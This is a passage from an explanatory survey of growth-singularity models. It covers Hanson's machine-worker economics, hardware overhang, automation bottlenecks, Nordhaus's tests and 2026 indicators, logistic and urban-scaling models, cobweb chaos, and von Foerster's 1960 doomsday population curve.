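| 100 | 233 | 923 | 12,400 | no finite value |

Capital becomes infinite in finite time only in the last column, where A is proportional to K^0.45, so capital grows at a rate proportional to K^1.45 and φ is 1.45. The column before it shows double exponential growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) called the finite-time outcome a Type II singularity and the double exponential outcome a Type I singularity. Copyable workers alone do not produce either type.

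### Hanson's machine workers

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), put numbers on the change from human to machine labour. He chose cautious assumptions, including diminishing returns to all inputs together, to rule out super-exponential growth. With his parameters, output is:

Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

M represents ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K represents all other capital, including education. Doubling every input raises output by 71%. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1% a year. The price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous rate of decline of 34.7% a year.

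At first a machine able to replace a worker costs more than the worker earns, so nobody builds one. The economy then grows at:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

The divisor is there because growth pays for more capital, which adds to growth. Once machine workers are cheap enough to build, the supply of labour depends on computer prices instead of births, and labour's exponent of 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

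(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

In Hanson's model, the doubling time of the world economy dropped from 16 years to 18 months. When Hanson raised the three exponents by a fifth and slowed general technology to keep the starting growth rate about the same, the doubling time dropped to less than six months.

Most of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If their price stopped falling, the second formula would give 1%/0.23, or 4.3% a year, which is the rate the economy started with. So Hanson's main result depends on Moore's law continuing through an economic upheaval. If computer prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be 25% a year.

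Hanson also let technology improve with experience, so that general technology depends on everything the economy has ever produced and computer prices depend on all the computers ever built. He set the strength of this learning to reproduce the 16-year doubling time. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising the machines' exponent by the same amount, then cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24 steady growth was no longer possible, and the growth rate kept rising. Sandberg listed this version among the variations that leave Hanson's essential conclusions unchanged, but it can replace a jump between two steady rates with growth that keeps accelerating. The result is also fragile, since a change of 0.01 in one exponent is enough to end steady growth.

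In the simplest version, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson instead ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over machines, with computers taking the jobs with the smallest advantage first. If people's advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up this range as it is a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year during the change.

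### Wages and ownership

Hanson compared workers to horses, which gained from better carriages and then lost their work to cars. In his model, wages rise as long as machines and people do different jobs, because each makes the other more productive. Once a machine can do a person's job, no employer will pay the person much more than the machine costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years.

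As output grows at 45% a year and pay per worker falls at 34.7%, the total labour force grows at about 80%, doubling every ten months. Hanson called this Malthusian. A machine's subsistence wage has to cover only its hardware and power, which might cost well below what a person needs for food.

Human incomes depend on who owns the machines. Over ten years at these rates, human wages fall by a factor of 32 while output rises 90-fold. Someone living on wages alone would be destitute. But if people as a group kept a constant fraction of all capital, their average income from it would rise about 78-fold after allowing for population growth. The model does not ensure that people keep that fraction or spread it evenly among themselves.

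The result is the same whether machines are property or free. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Joe Jenkins asked Hanson why he had assumed slavery for sentient beings. Hanson (1998) replied that he hadn't. Investors have to recover the cost of making a new mind, either by owning it or by lending it the money and collecting repayments from its wages.

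Wages are much higher if some work is still done only by humans, perhaps because customers like the status of a human waiter. Hanson considered a case in which purely human services retain an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of labour's original 0.25. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. If the switch happened overnight, human wages would drop to a fifth of their old level, but would then grow by about 30% a year and recover in under six years.

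The model includes land and raw materials only through diminishing returns, so it can't be used to predict when they would run short. Energy may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated that the energy used per calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer. This fall makes it easier to run minds, but helps less with the mines, factories and power stations that would have to supply them.

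### How much saving fast growth needs

A few months before the machine-intelligence paper, Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) considered fast growth from investors' point of view. People prefer to have things now, so they save only if the return makes up for waiting. Hanson put this impatience at 3% a year and added the growth rate of consumption per person, since people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save. In 1995 consumption per person grew by 2%, so the required return was 5%.

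In this model, better technology has little effect on the return on investment at first. It creates more projects worth funding, but people save more to fund them, so the return stays near 5%. Exceptionally good projects don't change this much, because investors race to be first and start them as soon as they promise an ordinary return. Hanson called this the slow mode. The fast mode begins when people are already saving nearly as much as they can, so better projects raise the return instead.

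The growth of total consumption can be written in terms of x, the fraction of capital that people use to make more capital, divided by the fraction of an investment's benefits that the investor receives. With Hanson's figures for impatience and for population growth, which was 1.4%, the formula is:

growth = 1.6% × x/(1 − x)

Hanson presented the equivalent formula as growth per person, but it gives total growth. In 1995, x was 68% and growth was 3.4%. If x rose to 90%, growth would be 14%. At 95% it would be 30%, and at 99% it would be 158%.

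Hanson estimated that x rose from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. He got his singularity date of around 2150 by extending the line to where x nears 100%. This is a weak basis for a date because there are only four points, the first rests on very crude data from two countries, and the model doesn't require x to rise in a straight line.

The fast mode also needs fine tuning. If investors receive half the benefits of their projects, as Hanson somewhat arbitrarily assumed, growth above 30% requires people to save between 47.5% and 50% of capital. Investment must also help people other than the investor, and the worst project anyone funds must pay extremely well. Hanson doubted that one invention could do all this. He argued that even nearly free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for delivery.

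Machine workers are a better candidate than cheap electricity because almost every project uses labour. But the formula holds only while the population grows more slowly than the 3% rate of impatience. If copied minds count as people who save and consume, a population that doubles every ten months grows far too fast for the formula to hold.

### Emulations and waiting hardware

The growth equations in Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) don't depend on how the machine minds are made. When he announced the paper, Hanson described its subject as "uploads or AIs". Uploads are brain emulations. An accurate enough emulation could do whatever mental work the original person can do, even if nobody understood how.

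Hanson wrote about emulations in 1994 and 2008. In Sandberg's summary, the population of emulations would grow until the cost or supply of hardware stopped it, while the economy would grow rapidly and individual wages would fall. Jenkins wondered whether minds would object to seeing thousands of copies of themselves, but noted that one willing mind would be enough.

How suddenly a population of copied minds appears depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the argument that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain will soon lead to human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a post about their talk, Sandberg (2010) noted that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the field had twenty times as many people, without an equally radical gain in machine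 intelligence. Software might depend on rare insights that have to come one after another, so ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten.

If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer anyone can afford, leaving little capacity for copies. The AI population can then grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving until the software is ready. Suppose a project could afford to run ten human-level minds when the hardware first becomes adequate. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives twenty years later, the same budget will run 10,240. Shulman and Sandberg called this a hardware overhang.

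Solomonoff's equations give the same pattern. If the software arrives 13.3 years later, computing is ten times cheaper by then, and the time from the software to the singularity falls from 11 years to 4.5 for the same spending. The singularity comes later, but people have less than half as long to react once the software exists.

Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect a late, sharp singularity, and he found it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one. If neuroscience is what delays brain emulation, surplus computing power, or overhang, will also build up before the first emulation runs. Some overhang can occur even when hardware is the limit, if training a mind takes much more computing than running it, because the computers used for training can then run many copies as soon as training ends.

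### Tasks that resist automation

The most serious objection to these growth rates is that machines can't do all the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, and described production as many interdependent tasks. If a large increase in one task can't make up for a shortage of another, the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy.

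How severe this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can replace another. Hanson's range of jobs has an elasticity of exactly 1, so purely human work slows growth without capping it. This is why the human services in his example only lengthen the doubling time. With an elasticity of one half, human work can cap output. Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks, and machines can do 80% of them in unlimited quantities at no cost. If people keep doing the other 20% as before, output rises fivefold. If all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, output rises 25-fold and stays there until something else changes.

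Steady automation can therefore produce steady growth. In the same example, if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and capital keeps up, output per person grows by about 2% a year, no matter how close the economy gets to full automation. This fits well with the past two centuries, in which new machines kept arriving without any lasting acceleration in growth.

How strong the bottleneck objection is depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and on whether it ever takes over all of them. If AI took over 10% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1%, growth in this example would be about 20%. If no essential task remained for people, there would be no bottleneck, and the economy would return to Y = aAK.

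Economists who accept most of this still disagree widely about how likely explosive growth is. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people now do. Matt Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability on growth at the low end of what they counted as explosive.

### Nordhaus's tests

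The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in American data that information technology was already replacing other inputs. In his model, all technical progress makes information capital, such as computers and software, more productive. If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is below 1, faster computers eventually stop adding to growth. If it is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100% and growth accelerates, even though computers improve at a constant rate.

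Nordhaus simulated the second case with a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year. Growth showed no dramatic change for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero. Machines in this model can never completely replace workers, so the few things that people add become more and more valuable. In Hanson's model, complete replacement is possible and leaves workers poor.

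The model predicts changes that should show up in economic statistics before the explosion. Nordhaus tested six of them. On the demand side, he also tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper fastest. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
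| Spending shifts towards goods with fast productivity growth | Slight shift the other way, costing up to 0.1 points of growth a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
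| Capital grows much faster than output | Ratio fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Positive, but over a century away |
| Wage growth accelerates | Slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus dropped the tests of capital prices and wages and added two others. The evidence on whether capital can easily replace labour was ambiguous, and he found no sign that faulty statistics were hiding a productivity boom. He still concluded that the singularity was not near.

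Hanson accepted the negative result and added in *Failed Singularity Model* that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1, which would rule out Nordhaus's explosion altogether. He said Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible one and asked for a simple model that fitted the data better. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus had relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technical change would look like.

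Hanson's model shows how Nordhaus's tests could miss an explosion in growth. In its simplest version, the economy grows at 4.3% a year until a machine worker becomes as cheap as a person, and at 45% a year afterwards. Data from before that point contain no trend towards faster growth to extrapolate. Nordhaus's tests are therefore good evidence against a gradual takeover by machines that was already under way by 2014, but much weaker evidence against a threshold that machines hadn't yet reached.

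### The same signs in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's 2021 set. The lab dropped his ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Capital might accumulate before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio, but in an economy run by machines each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, which would lower it.

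On 1 July 2026 the lab graded two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Growth in output, in labour productivity and in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) were all neutral. The lab had graded real interest rates neutral in an earlier version, but now graded them mild.

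The lab compares recent figures with what it would expect if each series had stayed flat after 2010, apart from its usual fluctuations. A share can therefore earn the top grade, "strong", just by continuing to rise at its old pace, and the lab reports that both strong indicators did this.

Capital's share of spending on a product is the indicator closest to manufactured labour, but it gets less attention than productivity. The lab calculates it by tracing each dollar spent on the product down the whole supply chain to see how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. A capital share of 100% would mean that machines were making more machines with no paid human work at any stage, as in Y = aAK. For electronics, the share was flat or slightly falling.

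Others think the change is starting. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), noted that output in American information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. He concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. The two readings are compatible, because if AI speeds up only a few industries, the national figures will barely move, as the bottleneck argument predicts.

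Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, modelled how quickly that could change. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That growth rate is still only a third of the rate Hanson calculated for an economy of machine workers.

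Investors are betting on growth well above the modest case. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes research that estimated how much economic growth would justify the spending of the five largest data-centre companies. That spending was about $380 billion in 2025, and the researchers expected it to reach $755 billion in 2026. In their model, average growth would have to rise from 2% to 7% a year. This figure reflects the companies' expectations, which may be wrong, since companies have overbuilt before.

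Whether the bet pays off depends partly on Nordhaus's demand-side test. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) asked whether people buy enough extra computing as it gets cheaper to raise total spending on it. For decades, falling prices and rising purchases have roughly cancelled out, leaving information technology with a stable share of the economy. Quiggin wrote on 29 November that AI could take over the economy if it breaks that pattern, but that most of the money invested in data centres will be lost if AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics. He thought the second outcome looked a bit more plausible, but that nobody could tell for sure.

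## Models with resource limits and recurring crises

Most of the models so far leave out limits, so when a quantity gets implausibly large, the modeller has to declare that the equation no longer applies. A few models in the survey include limits in their equations, and their growth can level off, collapse or go through repeated crises.

The simplest is the logistic equation:

X′ = r(K − X)X

K is the upper limit on X. While X is tiny, K − X is almost equal to K, so X grows exponentially at the rate rK. The percentage growth rate falls linearly as X rises, reaching half its original value at K/2 and zero at K. The yearly gain is largest at K/2, the inflexion point, which is the only thing in a logistic history that the word "singularity" could refer to. X continues to grow after that point, but more and more slowly.

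Material growth must slow down eventually. Sandberg pointed out that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as t³, the growth given by φ = 2/3. The case for a ceiling on knowledge is weaker. A one-kilogram object a metre in size could physically hold about 10⁴³ bits, so storage is hardly a constraint. But if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge might follow a logistic curve. Humanity would then go from almost no technology to almost all possible technology in a historically brief period.

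Suppose that X starts at 1 and initially grows by about 10% a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 7.39 |
| 40 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| 60 | 288 | 388 | 403 |
| 80 | 749 | 2,297 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 957 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

After twenty years X has grown sevenfold and the columns still differ by less than 1%. The only clue to the ceiling is the slight fall in the growth rate. In year 30, when X is about 20, a ceiling of 1,000 has lowered the rate from 10% to 9.8%. A researcher who could measure the current rate only to within 0.2 points could not rule out any rate from 9.6% to 10%, or any ceiling from 500 to infinity. But a tenfold error in K moves the midpoint by only 23 years, from year 69 with the lower ceiling to year 92 with the higher one.

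In *A world population growth model* (2014), the political scientist Rein Taagepera recalled that Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to world population in 1924 and forecast that it would level off at 2 billion. The population passed that number almost immediately. Their model left out technology, which was raising the limit on population at the time.

Curves that reach infinity in finite time are no better for locating a limit to growth. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) treats the dates at which the fitted curves become infinite as practically unrelated to any coming slowdown.

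### Population, technology and resources

In 1979 Taagepera published a model in which technology raises the ceiling and the use of resources lowers it. P is the population, T is technology and R is the remaining stock of nonrenewable resources. In Sandberg's version, the first equation is:

P′ = k₀ [1 − e^(−aTⁿ)] [1 − P(R + C)/(fT^q R)] P

The first bracket raises the population growth rate as technology improves, up to a maximum of k₀. If k₀ is 4% a year, increasing aTⁿ from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the rate from 0.04% to 0.38%, but increasing it from 1 to 10 raises the rate only from 2.5% to 4%.

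The second bracket is a logistic term that slows population growth as the population nears a ceiling of fT^q × R/(R + C). While R is much larger than the constant C, the ceiling depends almost entirely on technology. When R falls to C, the Earth can support only half as many people as the same technology would otherwise allow.

The second equation gives the speed of technical progress:

T′ = h [P/(U + P)]^m T

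In a small population, more people means faster progress. Once P is well above U, further people make almost no difference.

The third equation describes how fast people use up resources, and Taagepera had two versions of it. In both, use per person at first rises as technology improves. Beyond a technology level V, it levels off in one version and falls towards zero in the other, because advanced societies recycle nearly everything.

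Early in history, none of the limits matters much, and the equations reduce to P′ = kTⁿP and T′ = cPᵐT, where k and c are constants. Dividing one by the other and integrating shows that Tⁿ is proportional to Pᵐ, so P′ is proportional to P^(1+m), which is hyperbolic growth with φ = 1 + m. The exponent m would be 1 if only the number of potential inventors counted, as in Kremer's model, and higher if inventors also helped each other. Taagepera later estimated m at about 1.43 from world population between 400 and 1900.

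What happens next depends on which limit takes effect first.

| First change | Why it matters | Population growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Resources R fall to around C | The ceiling starts to drop | Levels off, and probably then declines |
| Technology T passes V | Each person's use of resources stops rising | Stays hyperbolic until another limit takes effect |
| Population P passes U, with resources left | More people no longer speed up invention, so technology grows exponentially | Becomes double exponential |

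None of these paths leads to infinity, because population can never grow faster than k₀. The double exponential also becomes an ordinary exponential once aTⁿ is large. Sandberg grouped that change with technology passing V, but hyperbolic growth can't continue beyond it. Taagepera noted that the model still has crises, in which growth can switch very quickly from one kind to another.

World population growth slowed before resources ran out, because of the fall in birth rates described earlier. These equations leave out that fall, as does Taagepera's revised model of 2014. His model is a logistic equation whose ceiling rises with technology, as in Korotayev's model, but approaches a final limit set by the Earth's land area.

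Taagepera estimated that limit at 10.2 billion people by fitting a curve to population since the year 400. Growth on this curve stops much more abruptly than logistic growth because technology keeps raising the carrying capacity almost to the end. The population takes 120 years to go from 10% to 25% of the limit (1822 to 1942), but only 26 years to go from 75% to 90% (2019 to 2045). On a logistic curve, these two periods would be equally long.

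United Nations forecasters had also predicted about 10 billion, using birth rates and the ages of people now alive. Their agreement with Taagepera supports his estimate more than the mechanism in his model. His curve fits badly before the year 400, and in preliminary work he had trouble reconciling his equation for technology with the data after 1950. With the forecast of 2 billion in mind, he also warned that projecting a limit from early growth can lead to major errors.

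### Why a growing city might need to keep innovating

Limits can also recur, if people overcome one and then grow until they meet the next. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, derived a model of this kind from measurements of hundreds of cities of different sizes. They fitted Y = Y₀X^β, where X is a city's population and Y is the total of something in it, such as wages or roads.

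| Quantity | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | −15% |

Wealth and invention show increasing returns in this table, while infrastructure shows economies of scale. Animals show only economies of scale. Larger species use less energy per kilogram and have slower heartbeats, whereas people walk about 23% faster in a city with ten times the population.

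To turn the exponents into a growth equation, Bettencourt and colleagues divided a city's resources between upkeep and expansion. Each resident costs R a year to maintain, and adding a resident costs E:

Y₀X^β = RX + EX′

X′ = (Y₀/E)X^β − (R/E)X

This is the power law from earlier, with φ = β and upkeep subtracted. Substituting u = X^(1−β) makes it easy to solve, because the equation becomes u′ = (β − 1)(R/E)(u − Y₀/R), and the gap between u and Y₀/R grows exponentially. With β above 1, u gets smaller as X gets larger, and X is infinite when u reaches zero. If s is the share of the city's resources that upkeep takes at the start, this happens after:

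t* = −(E/R) ln(1 − s)/(β − 1)

Bettencourt and colleagues interpreted E/R as the time an average person takes to become productive, roughly 20 years. If β is 1.15 and upkeep takes 80% of resources, the city's population initially grows by 1.25% a year and becomes infinite in year 215.

The formula works only if s is below 1. If upkeep takes more than the city produces, the population shrinks. Resources then fall faster than costs, so the shortage gets worse. The city in the example would start to shrink if its resources fell by more than a fifth. Increasing returns therefore also make collapse possible. With β below 1, a city would instead settle at a stable size, as a growing animal does.

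Bettencourt and colleagues expected any city to run short of resources before it reached the singularity, and then to stagnate and collapse unless it innovated. An innovation can help only if it changes the constants in the equation. Otherwise the city stays on the same curve, with the same blow-up date. For example, if shortages had reduced Y₀, an innovation that restored it would start a new cycle from a larger population.

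Each cycle leaves less time than the last. When upkeep takes a small share of resources, −ln(1 − s) is close to s, and the interval is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the population at the start of the cycle. With β = 1.15, starting ten times larger shortens a city's interval by a factor of about 1.4. The effect is stronger when upkeep takes a larger share. In the example above, starting ten times larger cuts the interval from 215 years to 111.

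If the first cycle lasts 50 years and population rises tenfold in each cycle, the cycles last about 50, 35, 25 and 18 years, and so on, and the whole infinite series takes 171 years. Innovation has then replaced one singularity with another, because the city would need infinitely many innovations by a finite date. This meets Ord's Zeno condition, but the condition fails as soon as innovations can't arrive any faster.

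Real cities would run out of people long before that. Growing tenfold four times would take a city from one million inhabitants to ten billion, more than the world's population, but would shorten the interval between crises by a factor of only four. Ever-shorter intervals are more plausible for wealth or technology, which have no such limit. Bettencourt and colleagues thought their conclusions probably applied to companies too.

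They estimated an interval of about 50 years for a city of a million. Their formula gives this with β = 1.1, but only 17 years with β = 1.15. As evidence for the cycles, they cited New York, where periods of accelerating growth became shorter, with brief slowdowns between them. The best fit had β = 1.09, so a tenfold larger population would shorten the interval by a factor of only 1.23. One city's history is weak evidence for such a small effect.

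### Do larger cities have increasing returns?

Like φ, β must be above 1 for a blow-up, and at 1.05 the singularity in the 215-year example would move to year 644.

One difficulty is deciding where a city ends. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, drew city boundaries in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added places from which a chosen percentage of people commuted in. Total income rose roughly in proportion to population wherever they drew the boundaries, which would rule out a blow-up driven by income.

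For patents, the estimate of β depended on which cities were included. Among cities with at least 10,000 people, β was above 1, but among those with at least 50,000, Arcaute and colleagues couldn't reject β = 1. Some places with more than 180,000 people had no patents in over a decade, while some with fewer than 2,000 had at least one. Cambridge, with its university, produced far more patents than its size would suggest.

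Many of these boundaries don't enclose anything that people would call a city. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), a formal statement of the theory, requires cities to be defined consistently at every size and applies only to their average properties. This is a fair objection to results from the more extreme boundaries, but Arcaute and colleagues also found little sign of increasing returns with the ordinary ones. They suggested that London might distort the pattern because it is a world city in a relatively small country.

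The estimate of β also depends on the statistical method. Researchers usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of population and output, which gives a small town as much weight as a large city. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) tried five statistical models on 15 sets of data. The models differed in how much they allowed cities of the same size to vary, and therefore in how much weight they gave large cities. For cinema visits in European cities, the usual method gave β = 1.46, while a model that allowed a different pattern of variation gave 1.00.

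Leitão and colleagues judged four of the 15 relationships to be linear, four to have β above 1 and three to have β below 1, and could not decide on the other four. Most of the data didn't fit any of the models properly. Still, the exponent for economic output in American metropolitan areas stayed between 1.11 and 1.14 in all five models, so that result doesn't depend on which one is used. They found that income in British cities was linear, using the boundaries from Arcaute's study.

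Later work hasn't ended the disagreement. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) used the same kind of test and, as its title indicates, reported increasing returns. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) argued for β = 1 for many social and economic measures, because a linear relationship that holds for any boundary is simpler than an exponent that changes with the boundary.

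Another objection is more damaging to the growth equation because it applies even if β is measured perfectly. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, showed that an exponent found by comparing many cities generally doesn't describe how any one of them grows. Suppose one city has a million people on 200 square kilometres and another has ten million on 1,000. Comparing them gives β = 0.7 for area, as if cities became denser as they grew. Yet each city might have kept the same density as it grew, in which case its own exponent would be exactly 1.

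In 19 real cities, area grew roughly in proportion to population within each city, but comparisons between the cities gave exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 for area against population. For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent between cities was 1.13 in 2006, while the average within cities was between 4 and 5.

The higher exponent doesn't mean that a blow-up is closer, because the growth equation depends on how much an additional resident adds to a city's resources, and neither exponent measures that. If a city's population grows by 1% a year while its total wages rise by 5% for any reason, including national trends, its exponent is about 5. Larger American cities do produce more per person, but their history, location or institutions may be responsible, and a smaller city wouldn't necessarily gain the same advantage by growing.

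### Prices that nobody can forecast

A market can also become unpredictable without any growth. Kay Hamacher objected in 2006 that the equations Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil had discussed were too coarse, because they left out competition, coordination and how people allocate resources. According to Sandberg, Hamacher instead used the cobweb model, which economists developed for goods that producers have to plan in advance.

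QuantEcon's *The Cobweb Model* explains the idea with soybeans. When the price is high, farmers plant more, and the next harvest floods the market. The price drops, so farmers plant something else, and the shortage that follows pushes the price up again. If D(q) is the price buyers will pay for a quantity q, and S(q) is the price at which producers will supply it, then:

pₜ₊₁ = D(qₜ)

qₜ₊₁ = S⁻¹(pₜ₊₁)

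The present quantity sets the price, and the price sets the next quantity. Depending on the two curves, the market may settle down, repeat a cycle or become chaotic, with tiny differences at the start growing until they dominate the outcome.

Suppose that a new technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, until the market is saturated and the price falls. Measuring price and quantity as fractions of their maximum, let D(q) = 4q(1 − q), and let producers supply an amount equal to the price. Two markets that start at 30.0% and 30.1% of maximum output develop as follows:

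| Season | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 62.0% |

Output never exceeds 100%, but after ten seasons a forecast based on the first market would be useless for the second. Small errors double each season on average, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten seasons. This limit is a prediction horizon, and the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow, determines how far away it is.

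Chaos in this example requires a demand curve that rises before it falls. If demand only falls and supply only rises, and producers expect the last price to continue, the basic model can settle, alternate between two values or swing increasingly widely, but it can't be chaotic. *Dynamics of the cobweb model with adaptive expectations* proves that chaos is possible even with these ordinary curves if producers adjust their expectations gradually. Gradual adjustment makes the swings smaller but can also make them irregular.

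Hamacher varied the parameters to imitate one product replacing another, and found that a prediction horizon became more likely. This is one possible reason rapid technological change could make markets harder to forecast. The horizon is much milder than Vinge's, because he expected superhuman minds to make the equations themselves obsolete. In the example, nobody can predict output in season 50, but anyone who knows the equations can predict that it will stay between zero and the maximum and average half the maximum in the long run.

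## Curves fitted to world population and output

Some researchers looked for a curve that matched the historical record, whereas modellers of cities, markets and resources start with a mechanism and work out its consequences. The most famous of these curves appeared in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated that human population would approach infinity on the date in the title if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

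### Humanity as a single player

They started with the equation N′ = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easy prey. If a falls linearly with N, the result is the logistic curve from the previous section, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

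Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate. In the language of game theory, animals that can't coordinate are many separate players, each gaining mostly at the others' expense. People form larger and larger coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition should be better at overcoming hazards, so they let a rise with N:

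a = a₀N^(1/k)

This makes N′ proportional to N^(1+1/k), the power law from earlier with φ = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

The argument resembles Kremer's later one about ideas, but they didn't specify what the cooperation produces, and they estimated the strength of the effect from the data.

They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and discarded any that seemed merely to repeat another. A least-squares fit then gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. This means φ is about 2.01, and the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The typical error was about 7%. (They printed a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², which is right only if k is exactly 1. With their value of k, it should be about 4.3 × 10⁻¹².)

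On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time left before it becomes infinite. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) put the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The three also applied the formula to the past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's data, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of the blow-up to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

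Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were reassured that they had to extend their curve only 4% beyond their last observation. That is a percentage of years, which is a misleading measure for a hyperbola. By their formula, the population doubled about five times between AD 1 and 1960 and would have had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 66 years.

### Why 13 November

The fit has an error of 5.5 years either way, so it can hardly be used to distinguish a blow-up in 2021 from one in 2032, let alone to pick a day. The date 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the exact day a joke, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* when that day arrived.

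It is harder to say how much of the rest was a joke. The paper argues that technology had kept people fed for over a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, so our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. MacEachern (2026) reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that, according to von Foerster's archive, the line originally had humanity choking. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, always defended the paper in print as if it were serious. He wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke too.

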